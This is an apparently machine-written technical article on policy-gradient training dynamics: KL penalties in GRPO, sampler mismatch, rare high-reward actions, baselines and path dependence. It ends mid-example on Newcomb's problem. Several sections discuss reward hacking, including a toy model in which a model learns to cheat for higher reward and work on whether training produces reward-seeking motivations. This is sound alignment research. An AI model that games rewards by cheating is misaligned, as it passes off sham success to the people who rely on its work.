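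GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. DeepSeekMath estimates this divergence with a formula whose value is correct on average. The formula's slope need not be correct on average, because the program differentiates the formula with the sampled answers held fixed, as in the frozen-sample loss.

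For a single choice, this gives the slope of the divergence with the two models swapped. If the reference app cycles with probability 0.5 and the current one with probability 0.8, the intended penalty has a slope of 0.22, but the program computes 0.30. Both divergences are fixed functions with their minimum at the reference model. For longer answers, the computed slope also leaves out how θ changes the earlier text that later tokens depend on.

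The placement of the penalty also matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that normalization rescales a penalty inside the reward but not one added afterward. The penalized objective is fixed only while the reference model is fixed. DeepSeekMath describes an iterative version that replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round, so the objective changes each round, even before the reward model changes.

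### When the sampling and training software disagree

Large training runs often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same θ, but their token probabilities can differ slightly because of rounding and the order of calculations. The samples then come from a policy μ, while the training program differentiates π_θ.

Suppose the app's training program gives cycling a probability of 0.50, but its sampling program actually picks it 52% of the time. If both actions earn a reward of 1, J is flat and the correct update is zero. The expected REINFORCE update is

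0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02,

so θ moves toward the bicycle for no reason. A baseline of 1 would remove the error here, but in general a baseline no longer averages to exactly zero, because the proof requires samples from π_θ.

Small differences in token probabilities can compound over a long answer. If the sampling program gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the training program does, it produces that answer about 2.7 times as often. Differences with random signs would mostly cancel.

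Importance weighting by π_θ/μ corrects the expected update, provided that μ's probabilities come from the software that generated the answer. This ratio can be very noisy for long answers. Some programs instead recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which makes every ratio 1 on the first step and hides the mismatch without correcting it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, for language models, the surrogate and the true improvement match in value and gradient where π equals the sampling policy μ. If the training and generation software compute different probabilities, training does not start at that point, even on a new batch.

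In that situation, a single θ defines two slightly different policies, each with its own expected return. An uncorrected update combines samples from one policy with gradients from the other, so in general it is not the exact gradient of either return.

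## A rare action with a large reward: the policy's own probabilities in the exact gradient

Even the exact gradient depends on how the policy currently behaves, because it weights each action by the policy's probability of taking it. An action that the policy almost never takes therefore has almost no effect on the update unless its reward is enormous.

This matters for a dispute in AI alignment about whether training selects models that maximize reward. The dispute came up in the comments on a post by LawrenceC about shard theory, the idea that reinforcement learning builds many situation-specific drives instead of one overall goal. One commenter argued that agents maximize reward at least in the situations they trained on, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects for that. The AI researcher Alex Turner disagreed. He imagined that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft,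 could trigger a glitch worth a million points with 300 precise actions. Training would not find the glitch in any realistic time, because "SGD isn't updating the agent on things which didn't happen". Turner concluded that SGD doesn't select for reward maximizers.

J is an average over every episode that could happen, so it includes the glitch whether or not a particular batch contains it, but it weights the glitch by its probability. If the policy took each of the 300 actions with probability 0.9, it would complete the sequence about twice in 100 trillion attempts, and the million points would add about 0.00000002 to J.

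Sampling makes this worse, but we can ignore it and suppose that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. One unit of time then corresponds to, for example, 100 updates with a step size of 0.01.

### Two actions

Take the commuter's app with a reward of 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the bus. The slope of J is p(1 − p), so θ rises at that rate. Each unit of θ in turn changes p by p(1 − p), so p rises at the rate p²(1 − p)². That is 0.0081 at p = 0.1 but only 0.000001 at p = 0.001. The time needed to get from p to 0.5 is

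1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 · log((1 − p)/p),

which is about 13 time units from p = 0.1 and about 1,013 from p = 0.001. Nearly all of the longer time comes from the 1/p term. An app that starts with one bicycle ride in a million needs about a million time units.

A larger reward speeds this up in proportion. If the reward for the bicycle were 1,000, the app's probability of choosing it would rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in about one time unit. Turner's glitch also has a large reward, but its probability is far smaller. If each of the 300 actions had its own parameter and a starting probability of 0.9, and there were no other rewards, exact ascent would need about 19 million time units to make the glitch likely.

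In these examples the best action at least gains probability from the start. With a third action, it can lose probability first.

### Three actions

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and 10, and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. The policy is a softmax, the usual choice for language models. Each action has its own parameter θ_a, and its probability is e^(θ_a) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. The expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.91.

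For a softmax policy, the derivative of J with respect to θ_a is the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the version for multi-step tasks, which also multiplies by how often the policy visits the state.

| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of θ_a | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
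| 1 | 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.0810 | +0.017 |
| 0 | 0.099 | −0.91 | −0.0901 | −0.154 |
| 10 | 0.001 | +9.09 | +0.0091 | −0.055 |

The last column follows from the one before it. An action gains probability only if its parameter rises faster than the average parameter, weighted by probability. That average rises at

0.9 × 0.0810 − 0.099 × 0.0901 + 0.001 × 0.0091 = 0.0640.

The parameter of the best action rises at only 0.0091, so its log-probability changes at 0.0091 − 0.0640 = −0.055. Its advantage is about 100 times that of the action with reward 1, but its probability is 900 times smaller. J still rises, at 0.0148, because the policy is shifting probability from the action with reward 0 to the one with reward 1.

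Following the exact gradient from there gives:

| Time | Pays 1 | Pays 0 | Pays 10 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.100% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 96.2% | 3.7% | 0.071% | 0.97 |
| 60 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.053% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.18% | 1.01 |

The best action loses almost half of its probability before it starts to recover at around time 60. Its probability reaches 50% at about time 235, and J then climbs toward 10. The learning curve is flat from time 20 to time 200, so someone who watched only that part of the run might conclude that training had finished, even though the model was receiving only a tenth of the available reward.

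Turner suggested in a footnote, without having checked the math, that the policy might settle on its existing strategies so quickly that the chance of finding the glitch shrinks exponentially, and even an endless run might miss it. For this softmax policy, the decline is slower than exponential. As long as the policy has learned nothing from the glitch, the probability of the action paying 0 eventually falls as 1/(2t), and the log-probability of the glitch decreases at a rate equal to that probability. The glitch's probability is then proportional to 1/√t, and the expected number of encounters grows as √t, without limit. An endless run would therefore find the glitch, though at a starting probability of two in 100 trillion this doesn't matter in practice. Other update rules could behave differently.

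### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory has a standard model of selection, the replicator equation, in which the share π(a) of each type in a population changes at the rate

π(a) · [r(a) − J].

Here r(a) is the payoff of type a and J is the population's average payoff. The log of a type's share therefore grows at a rate equal to its advantage. The best type always gains share, however rare it is, as long as it is present.

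Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared this with the softmax policy gradient, under which the log-probability of action a changes at the rate

π(a) · A(a) − Σ_b π(b)² · A(b),

where A is the advantage. The first term has an extra factor of π(a) that the replicator equation lacks, and the second is the weighted average from the three-action example. In that example, the replicator equation would make the best action's log-probability rise at 9.09 instead of falling at 0.055, and the action would reach 50% at time 0.76.

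The two time scales are not directly comparable, because a larger step size would speed up either process. A fairer comparison is how much each process slows when the action starts out rare. In the two-action case, lowering the initial probability p from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the replicator equation's time from 2.2 to 6.9 units, about threefold. The same change makes the policy gradient take 76 times as long.

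The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor because it measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, not how much θ changes. At p = 0.001, a large change in θ barely affects what the app does, so the natural gradient allows a larger step. It divides the slope, p(1 − p), by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to θ, which for this app is also p(1 − p). The result is 1, so θ rises at a constant rate and p rises at the rate p(1 − p), which matches the replicator equation. For a softmax over any number of actions, the natural gradient changes each action's parameter at a rate equal to that action's advantage, which again gives the replicator equation.

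The ordinary and natural gradient methods both ascend the same J. Selection in the biological sense is thus compatible with ascent on expected return, but the ordinary gradient adds a bias toward actions that are already probable. The natural gradient removes this bias only from the expected update. A learner still has to sample an action to learn its reward, and an action with probability 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 samples.

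Hennes and colleagues tested how the extra factor affects learning when a bad action becomes a good one. Their learner played matching pennies, winning when it chose the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw the payoffs of all its actions every round, so it did not have to estimate them by sampling. They measured regret, the difference between the total reward of the best single action and the learner's total reward. For Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps, regret stayed nearly constant as they made the game longer. For the softmax gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, it grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, even though they tuned the step size for each game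 length. By the time the opponent switched, the softmax learner had made tails so unlikely that it was slow to start choosing tails again.

### Guaranteed convergence and extreme delays

Later in the thread, a commenter told Turner that his objection would be much stronger as a claim about practice, because algorithms run to convergence might well produce agents that care about reward, but nobody runs them that long. Turner answered that this was part of his reasoning. The theory of exact gradients supports the distinction between running an algorithm to convergence and running it for as long as people do in practice.

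Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradients with exact updates converge to the best possible return if the policy has separate parameters for each state and any state can be the starting state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* showed that the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The three-action example must therefore converge to the best possible return.

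But the 1/t guarantee includes a constant that can be very large. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, point out that it grows with the inverse square of the best action's lowest probability during training. In the three-action example, that inverse square is 1 million at the start and about 3.6 million once the best action's probability has fallen to 0.053%. The constant depends on the path that training takes, so nobody can calculate it from the starting policy alone.

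Li and colleagues constructed tasks in which the delay is extreme. No state has more than three actions, the policy starts out choosing evenly among them, and episodes are equally likely to start in any state. The updates are exact. Yet for discount factors above 0.96 and enough states, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 (with rewards between −1 and 1) is at least

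(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))),

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter.

The delay builds up along a chain of states. The number of updates needed to learn each key state is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Every state is an equally likely starting point, so rare visits don't cause this delay, whereas they did in Kakade and Langford's example.

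The natural gradient has a much better guarantee on such tasks. The number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues think this helps explain the practical success of TRPO and PPO, which build on the natural gradient. Another remedy is to penalize the policy when any action's probability gets close to zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a bound for this method that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. The penalty depends only on θ, so training still climbs a fixed function, though a different one from J.

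### Ray interference

Large models share parameters across situations, so learning one behavior can make another less likely. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied how this interacts with the extra probability factor in the exact gradient.

Their smallest example translates easily to the commuter. Suppose the app now sees a weather forecast and earns 1 for cycling on a dry morning or taking the bus on a wet one. It has one parameter for each forecast and a third that makes the bicycle more likely in any weather. Let J₁ be the probability of the right choice on a dry morning, and J₂ on a wet one. The objective is J₁ + J₂, and under exact ascent

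rate of J₁ = 2 · J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂),

with the same formula for J₂ after swapping the two. The negative term comes from the shared parameter, which dry mornings push up and wet mornings push down.

At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, J₂ rises at 0.069 while J₁ falls at 0.003. The app gets worse at the task it already does badly because the other task has a larger gradient, which mostly determines how the shared parameter changes. Once the app performs almost perfectly on wet mornings, that gradient shrinks and J₁ can recover, but by then J₁ may be very low. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, the total rises at about 0.0002, roughly 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

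Schaul and colleagues started runs at low performance and found that 20% of them passed through a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations and eight actions, most runs learned the last few situations one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Both conditions are necessary for the long plateaus. The plateaus mostly disappeared when each situation had separate parameters. They also disappeared when Schaul and colleagues kept the shared parameter but used supervised learning, which gives the app the right choice for each forecast. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, supervised learning raises both probabilities, at rates of 0.099 and 0.105.

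The supervised update is the gradient of log J₁ + log J₂. The slope of log J₁ is the slope of J₁ divided by J₁, and this division cancels the extra factor. Rare successes are therefore learned slowly because the objective is expected return. Training on a different fixed function can avoid this, for example log p, which rejection sampling with large groups approximately performs gradient ascent on.

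Schaul and colleagues also removed the plateaus by having a random policy choose the actions. This works only without importance weights, because they would make the expected update equal to the gradient of J again, including the factor that makes it small.

They caution that deep reinforcement learning does not always produce plateaus, even on complex tasks, and suggest that common engineering techniques may prevent them by accident.

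### Rare ways of thinking

The same arithmetic applies if the softmax chooses among whole policies instead of single actions. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed a model that mixes several fixed policies using trainable softmax weights. They proved that exact ascent eventually drives to zero the weight of every policy whose reward is below the highest. If two policies tie for the highest reward and start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing, whereas under the replicator equation it would stay constant.

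They also trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were identical. This is close to what people mean by selection, but both candidates were inside one model, which sampled each of them often during training.

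A high-reward action can take much longer to become the most likely one if it starts out rare. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes a model that can attempt a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If both start out equally likely, exact gradient ascent leads to cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful solution first and shifts to cheating only with much more training. A model that is otherwise entirely faithful takes about 2,500 time units to reach cheating half the time if cheating starts at 0.1%, and 2.5 million if it starts at one in a million.

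Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, allow for such delays. They predict which "cognitive patterns" (computations that influence an AI's actions) a trained model will have from two factors. The first is how strongly training reinforces a pattern because of the behavior it causes. The second is an implicit prior, which covers everything else that makes a pattern likely, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning. They think many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never explored them. This agrees with Turner's point about the glitch but still describes training as selection.

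Mallen and Shlegeris loosely compare their model to Bayesian inference, with selection updating the prior. The replicator equation fits this comparison exactly, since each pattern's share after time t is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(r·t). The reward therefore changes the odds between two patterns by the same factor however rare one of them is. Under the softmax policy gradient, how fast a pattern's odds change also depends on its probability, so a rewarded pattern with a low prior both starts with low odds and gains slowly. If real training resembles the softmax gradient more than the replicator equation, the prior matters more than it would in Bayesian inference.

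*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the behavioral selection model into equations to study when training would produce a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons this way or relies on habits specific to that task, and its skill at each approach improves in proportion to how often it uses that approach. A rare approach therefore hardly improves at first, even if it could eventually do better. The post compares the resulting dynamics to the replicator equation with some additions.

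One of these additions is transfer between tasks. If reasoning about reward in one environment makes it more likely in others, many small updates add up. When reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers well, while task-specific habits hardly transfer, it becomes dominant once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Training on diverse tasks could therefore make a pattern common even if it would stay rare on any one of them. The evidence so far comes from simulations of the equations with up to 10,000 environments. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving at a task through one approach doesn't improve the other, and proposes testing the equations on small, purpose-built language models.

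## Two runs from the same start: what sampling noise changes

If two runs follow the exact gradient from the same parameters, they take the same path. In practice, a learner estimates the gradient from samples, so the two runs can draw different actions, make different updates and then collect their next samples with different policies. Differences caused by sampling can therefore grow, even though J is the same function for both runs.

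### How one draw affects the next

Suppose the commuter's app earns a reward of 1 for the bicycle and 0.7 for the bus. It starts at θ = 0, where the probability of cycling is p = 0.5, and updates after every choice. The step size is 4, large enough to make the effect easy to see.

Without a baseline, choosing the bicycle changes θ by 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.0, and choosing the bus changes it by 4 × 0.7 × (−0.5) = −1.4. So p becomes 0.88 in one run and 0.20 in the other. With a baseline of 0.85, the two changes are 4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 4 × (−0.15) × (−0.5) = 0.3, so both runs move to θ = 0.3 and p = 0.57. The expected update is 0.3 with or without the baseline, because the baseline is constant and its contribution averages to zero.

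Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the expected update either. But without a baseline, choosing the bus first would then move θ to −21.4, where the app chooses cycling about once in two billion mornings.

With the original rewards and no baseline, a run that keeps drawing the bus goes like this:

| Bus choices so far | θ | p | Chance that the next choice is the bus | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
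| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | +0.30 |
| 1 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 80% | +0.19 |
| 2 | −1.95 | 0.12 | 88% | +0.13 |
| 3 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 91% | +0.10 |
| 4 | −2.56 | 0.07 | 93% | +0.08 |

About 32% of runs choose the bus four times in a row, compared with 6% if p had stayed at 0.5. The expected update is positive, toward the bicycle, in every row of the table. After one bus choice, for example, the next update has a 20% chance of moving 3.2 toward the bicycle and an 80% chance of moving 0.55 away from it.

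*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about a simplified model of fine-tuning. From an even starting policy, sampling changes certain parameters by an amount that averages to zero. Once those parameters have moved, later updates follow, on average, the exact gradient at the new point, so the effect of the early noise need not average out.

Noise in supervised learning lacks this feedback, because an unlucky step doesn't make the next unlucky record more likely. Suppose the app instead learns to imitate its owner from the file of seven bicycle mornings and three bus mornings, again with a step size of 4. A bus record moves θ from 0 to −2.0, an even larger step than before. But the next record still has a 70% chance of being a bicycle morning, and because the app now gives cycling a low probability, that record would move θ up by 3.5. Supervised runs can also end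 in different places, for example if the landscape has several peaks.

Larger batches reduce the noise. At θ = 0, the update from one draw has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.17. Taking 100 steps with a step size of 0.04 has nearly the same effect, since p hardly changes between draws. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) analyzes language-model training on a single problem by treating each possible response as an action. In that analysis, averaging n responses leaves the expected update unchanged and divides the main noise-dependent term in its convergence bound by n.

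### Whether a bad streak can last forever

After t bus choices in a row, the app's probability of cycling is roughly 1/(2.8t). The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so every streak eventually ends, but the average streak length is infinite.

Runs settle on one choice faster with the natural gradient. With a step size of 1, the first step moves θ to 2.0 or −1.4, as before. After that, each bus choice lowers θ by at least 0.7, which roughly halves p in a long streak. The chances of cycling during a streak now have a finite sum, so the streak may never end. The table gives the share of runs that have chosen only the bus.

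| Choices so far | p stays at 0.5 | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% | 33% |
| 100 | Almost none | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 5% | 33% |

In a third of the natural-gradient runs, the agent never chooses the bicycle, even though the natural method is the faster of the two at learning to cycle when the gradients are exact.

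Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this pattern committal behavior in *Beyond variance reduction*. They tested the natural gradient on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which reinforces even the worthless action whenever the learner takes it. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worthless action. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the natural gradient has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever.

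Chung and colleagues tested the usual explanation for why baselines help, that they reduce variance, by comparing pairs of baselines with the same variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one equally far below it. Their task had three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy chose the best action only 0.6% of the time. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline, settled on the action with reward 0.7.

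The sign of each update explains the difference. When the baseline is below 0.7, drawing the second-best action makes that action more likely. When the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, every draw raises the probability of the best action relative to the others. Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline in this range guarantees convergence to the best action in their example, while the minimum-variance baseline can fail to converge to it.

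They found a similar pattern in a simulated building with four rooms, where the nearer goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave 1. Across 50 runs per baseline, policies trained with low baselines lost their randomness sooner. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned better returns but had not fully converged by the end. These runs used the natural gradient with exact action values, so critic error did not affect the results.

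Another remedy is to have a separate policy choose the actions. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, provided that importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies and the separate policy's probability of choosing each action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, if at all. J and the expected update are unchanged, but an unlucky update can no longer cut off the data that would correct it.

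### Fast methods and reliable methods

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares three methods for training a softmax policy on a problem with a single decision. With exact gradients, the gap to the best return shrinks exponentially fast for the natural gradient and for a method that rescales every gradient to the same length, but only as 1/t for the ordinary gradient. With sampled actions and no baseline, the ordinary gradient still converges in probability to the best return, but each of the two faster methods has a positive probability of settling on a worse action.

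Mei and colleagues trace this to how quickly a method commits to an action that it keeps drawing, which they call its committal rate. They proved that a learner with only its own samples can either reach the best action with probability 1, no faster than 1/t, or go faster with some chance of failure. Their analysis assumes that every reward is positive and observed without noise. These conditions favor commitment, because a positive reward with no baseline reinforces whatever the learner just did.

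*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that the natural gradient does reach the best action, at a rate of 1/t, if the baseline is the policy's expected return. With noisy rewards, the proof also requires a particular rule for shrinking the step size. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't be the reason it works. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the best action's probability from vanishing. The proof uses the policy's exact expected return, which real programs have to estimate.

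### What the convergence guarantees leave out

The standard guarantee for noisy gradient methods applies to any smooth function. The estimates must be right on average and have bounded variance, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t. The slope at the learner's position then approaches zero, which means that the learner approaches stationary points. Chung and colleagues give the usual bound for a single step of size α:

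expected gain in J ≥ (α − Lα²/2) · ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) · variance,

where L limits how quickly the slope of J can change. For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the cost of noise to α², so small enough steps improve J on average. The bound treats noise as something that slows the climb. It has no term for the effect of today's noise on tomorrow's data.

It also doesn't establish which stationary point a run approaches, or how soon. In the commuter's example, the slope is 0.3p(1 − p), which is close to zero both for an app that almost always selects cycling and for one that almost always selects the bus.

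For a single choice with a softmax policy, researchers have proved much more. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) showed that the ordinary sampled gradient reaches the best action with a small enough constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) showed that any constant step size works with probability 1, assuming bounded rewards and no ties between the actions' average rewards. The proof first shows that the learner cannot draw only one action forever, and then that it cannot draw only inferior ones forever. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose actions share parameters through a linear formula, under conditions on the formula's features.

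These theorems describe endless runs, but *Small steps no more* also reports simulations of finite ones. The test problem had four actions, with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and the simulations included ten runs of a million steps at each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the best action. One run at step size 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from it after a million steps. The earlier theorem for constant step sizes requires a step size below about 0.00007 on this problem.

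In a finite run, the step size needed depends on the rewards. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm with noisy rewards. With two actions, the algorithm learns near-optimally if the step size is slightly below the difference between their average rewards. In the commuter's example that difference is 0.3, so a step size of 4 is far too large.

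In the two-action example, the expected update always favored the bicycle. With more actions, noise can do more damage because it can make the expected update favor a worse action. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and all the others have a reward of 0. If the policy gives each of the two a probability of 0.15, the exact gradient raises the better action's parameter faster, at 0.107 compared with 0.092. But if noise has shifted their probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the rates are 0.072 and 0.124, so the expected update increases the second-best action's lead. This happens because an action's parameter changes in proportion to its current probability.

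Lattimore describes the algorithm as picking a winner at random between the two good actions while the bad ones die out. By the time the bad actions are negligible, one of the good ones may have nearly all the probability. If it is the worse of the two, recovery is very slow. Lattimore constructed tasks in which the total shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the run unless the step size is at most about the square of the gap between the top two actions. The accompanying simulations used a gap of 0.002, whose square is 0.000004. The construction needs many actions, and the effect did not appear in simulations with three.

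Lattimore's follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a matching guarantee for ordinary discrete steps. Its step size also has to shrink with the square of the smallest gap, which Lattimore calls "disappointing". These results are consistent with convergence at any constant step size, because a run can waste nearly all of a long but finite training period and still find the best action eventually.

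### Which right answer a language model learns

In GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer never gets a positive score, so a run can't keep directly reinforcing a wrong answer it happened to sample. If every possible answer had its own parameter, each new group of samples would therefore raise the probability of answering correctly or leave it unchanged. In a real model, answers share parameters, so an update on one prompt can still make the model worse on another.

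Luck still affects which groups contain a right answer. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no success, so they produce no update. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, had this problem when training models to recover from corrupted reasoning. Larger groups took a lot of compute, so they added a term that trains the model to imitate its own repairs, which changes the objective.

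Sampling noise can also determine which of several correct answers the model comes to favor. J depends only on their total probability, so shifting probability from one to another doesn't change it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a case of this in diffusion language models, which can produce the same text through many sequences of steps. If the model happens to sample one path more often early on, that path gets more positive updates and becomes still more likely. The paper calls this trajectory locking and presents it as an explanation of why variety shrinks in practice, not as a theorem about exact updates.

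The exact update can also reduce variety even without noise, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' analysis of equally rewarded policies. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same when they modeled GRPO as competition among recurring ways of solving a problem. Sampling adds random fluctuations, which they compare to genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene is in a finite population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many answers. Noise should therefore matter most when two correct approaches start almost equally likely.

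*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar bias in a small simulation with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. When the initial policy was already concentrated on a few tokens, REINFORCE favored the most likely one, and the effect grew over repeated updates.

There is less evidence from full-size training. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, using groups of eight and running five random seeds per setting, but they varied the checker's error rate, not the amount of sampling noise. To measure path dependence, researchers would need to train the same model many times with the same prompts and settings, then compare how the finished models behave, since two models with the same score may have learned different solutions.

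### Path dependence and the selection metaphor

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant warned that describing training as selection can mislead if taken to mean that training picks evenly from all the models that score well. Gradient descent favors models surrounded by a large region of fairly good ones, and in reinforcement learning the training data also shift as the agent changes. Another participant suggested that supervised learning depends little on the path training takes, because its gradients are exact, while reinforcement learning depends on it heavily, because updates influence future data. This participant was less sure that this influence creates attractors, states that runs fall into and stay in.

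The point about surrounding regions is sound, but it applies to any local search, whether or not the data shift.

Under exact gradient ascent, two runs from the same start stay together even though the data change at every step, so shifting data alone do not make training path-dependent. Runs separate when sampling noise changes the policy, which then changes what the learner samples next. The second participant was right about this feedback but wrong about exact gradients, since supervised learning normally uses noisy batches too.

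Whether there are attractors depends on the algorithm. With the sampled natural gradient and no baseline, or a badly chosen one, a run can stay stuck on a worse action forever. A run using the ordinary softmax gradient on a single choice without ties eventually escapes, though it can be stuck for a million steps. This also counts against another claim from the discussion, that the set of models a run can still reach only narrows. In simulations from *Small steps no more*, one run with a step size of 100 made almost no progress for a long period and then recovered.

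The post under discussion separates two claims that the word "selection" tends to merge: that a model would score highly, and that training is likely to produce it. J determines whether the first is true, while the second also depends on the starting point, step size, batch size, baseline and luck. Chung and colleagues concluded that treating reinforcement learning as black-box optimization of J may not be enough to design good algorithms, because the current parameters affect all later ones through the data collected with them. Their baseline experiments support this, since changing the baseline leaves J and its gradient unchanged but still changes which policy a run ends with.

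## When the environment responds to the policy: predictors, retrained reward models and other learners

In the cases so far, the policy affected its environment only through the actions it took. Some environments also respond to the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which. On careful days it has fewer accidents, and its trips take only a little longer. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know how they behave, some drivers start to cut in front of them, and careful driving loses part of its advantage.

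If other drivers respond to the current policy by a fixed rule, J is still a fixed function, because each θ has one expected return that includes their response. But their behavior may also depend on the cars they met last year, or they may be learners with parameters of their own. The same θ can then give different expected returns at different times, so the expected return is not a function of θ alone. Even when J is a fixed function of θ, the usual update may not be its gradient, because the policy gradient theorem requires an environment that does not depend on θ.

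### A predictor that knows the policy

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The player can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

For a smaller version, let p = σ(θ) be the probability that a policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows p and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The transparent box always holds 1. The opaque box is worth 10p on average whichever action the policy takes, and taking both boxes adds 1, so

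J = 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

J is highest when the policy always takes one box, and its slope in θ is 9p(1 − p).

Suppose first that the predictor fills the box by its own random draw, independently of the action that the policy then draws. At p = 0.5, REINFORCE gives these sampled updates:

| Action | Opaque box | Probability | Reward | Sampled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | 0.25 | 10 | +5 |
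| One box | Empty | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Full | 0.25 | 11 | −5.5 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |

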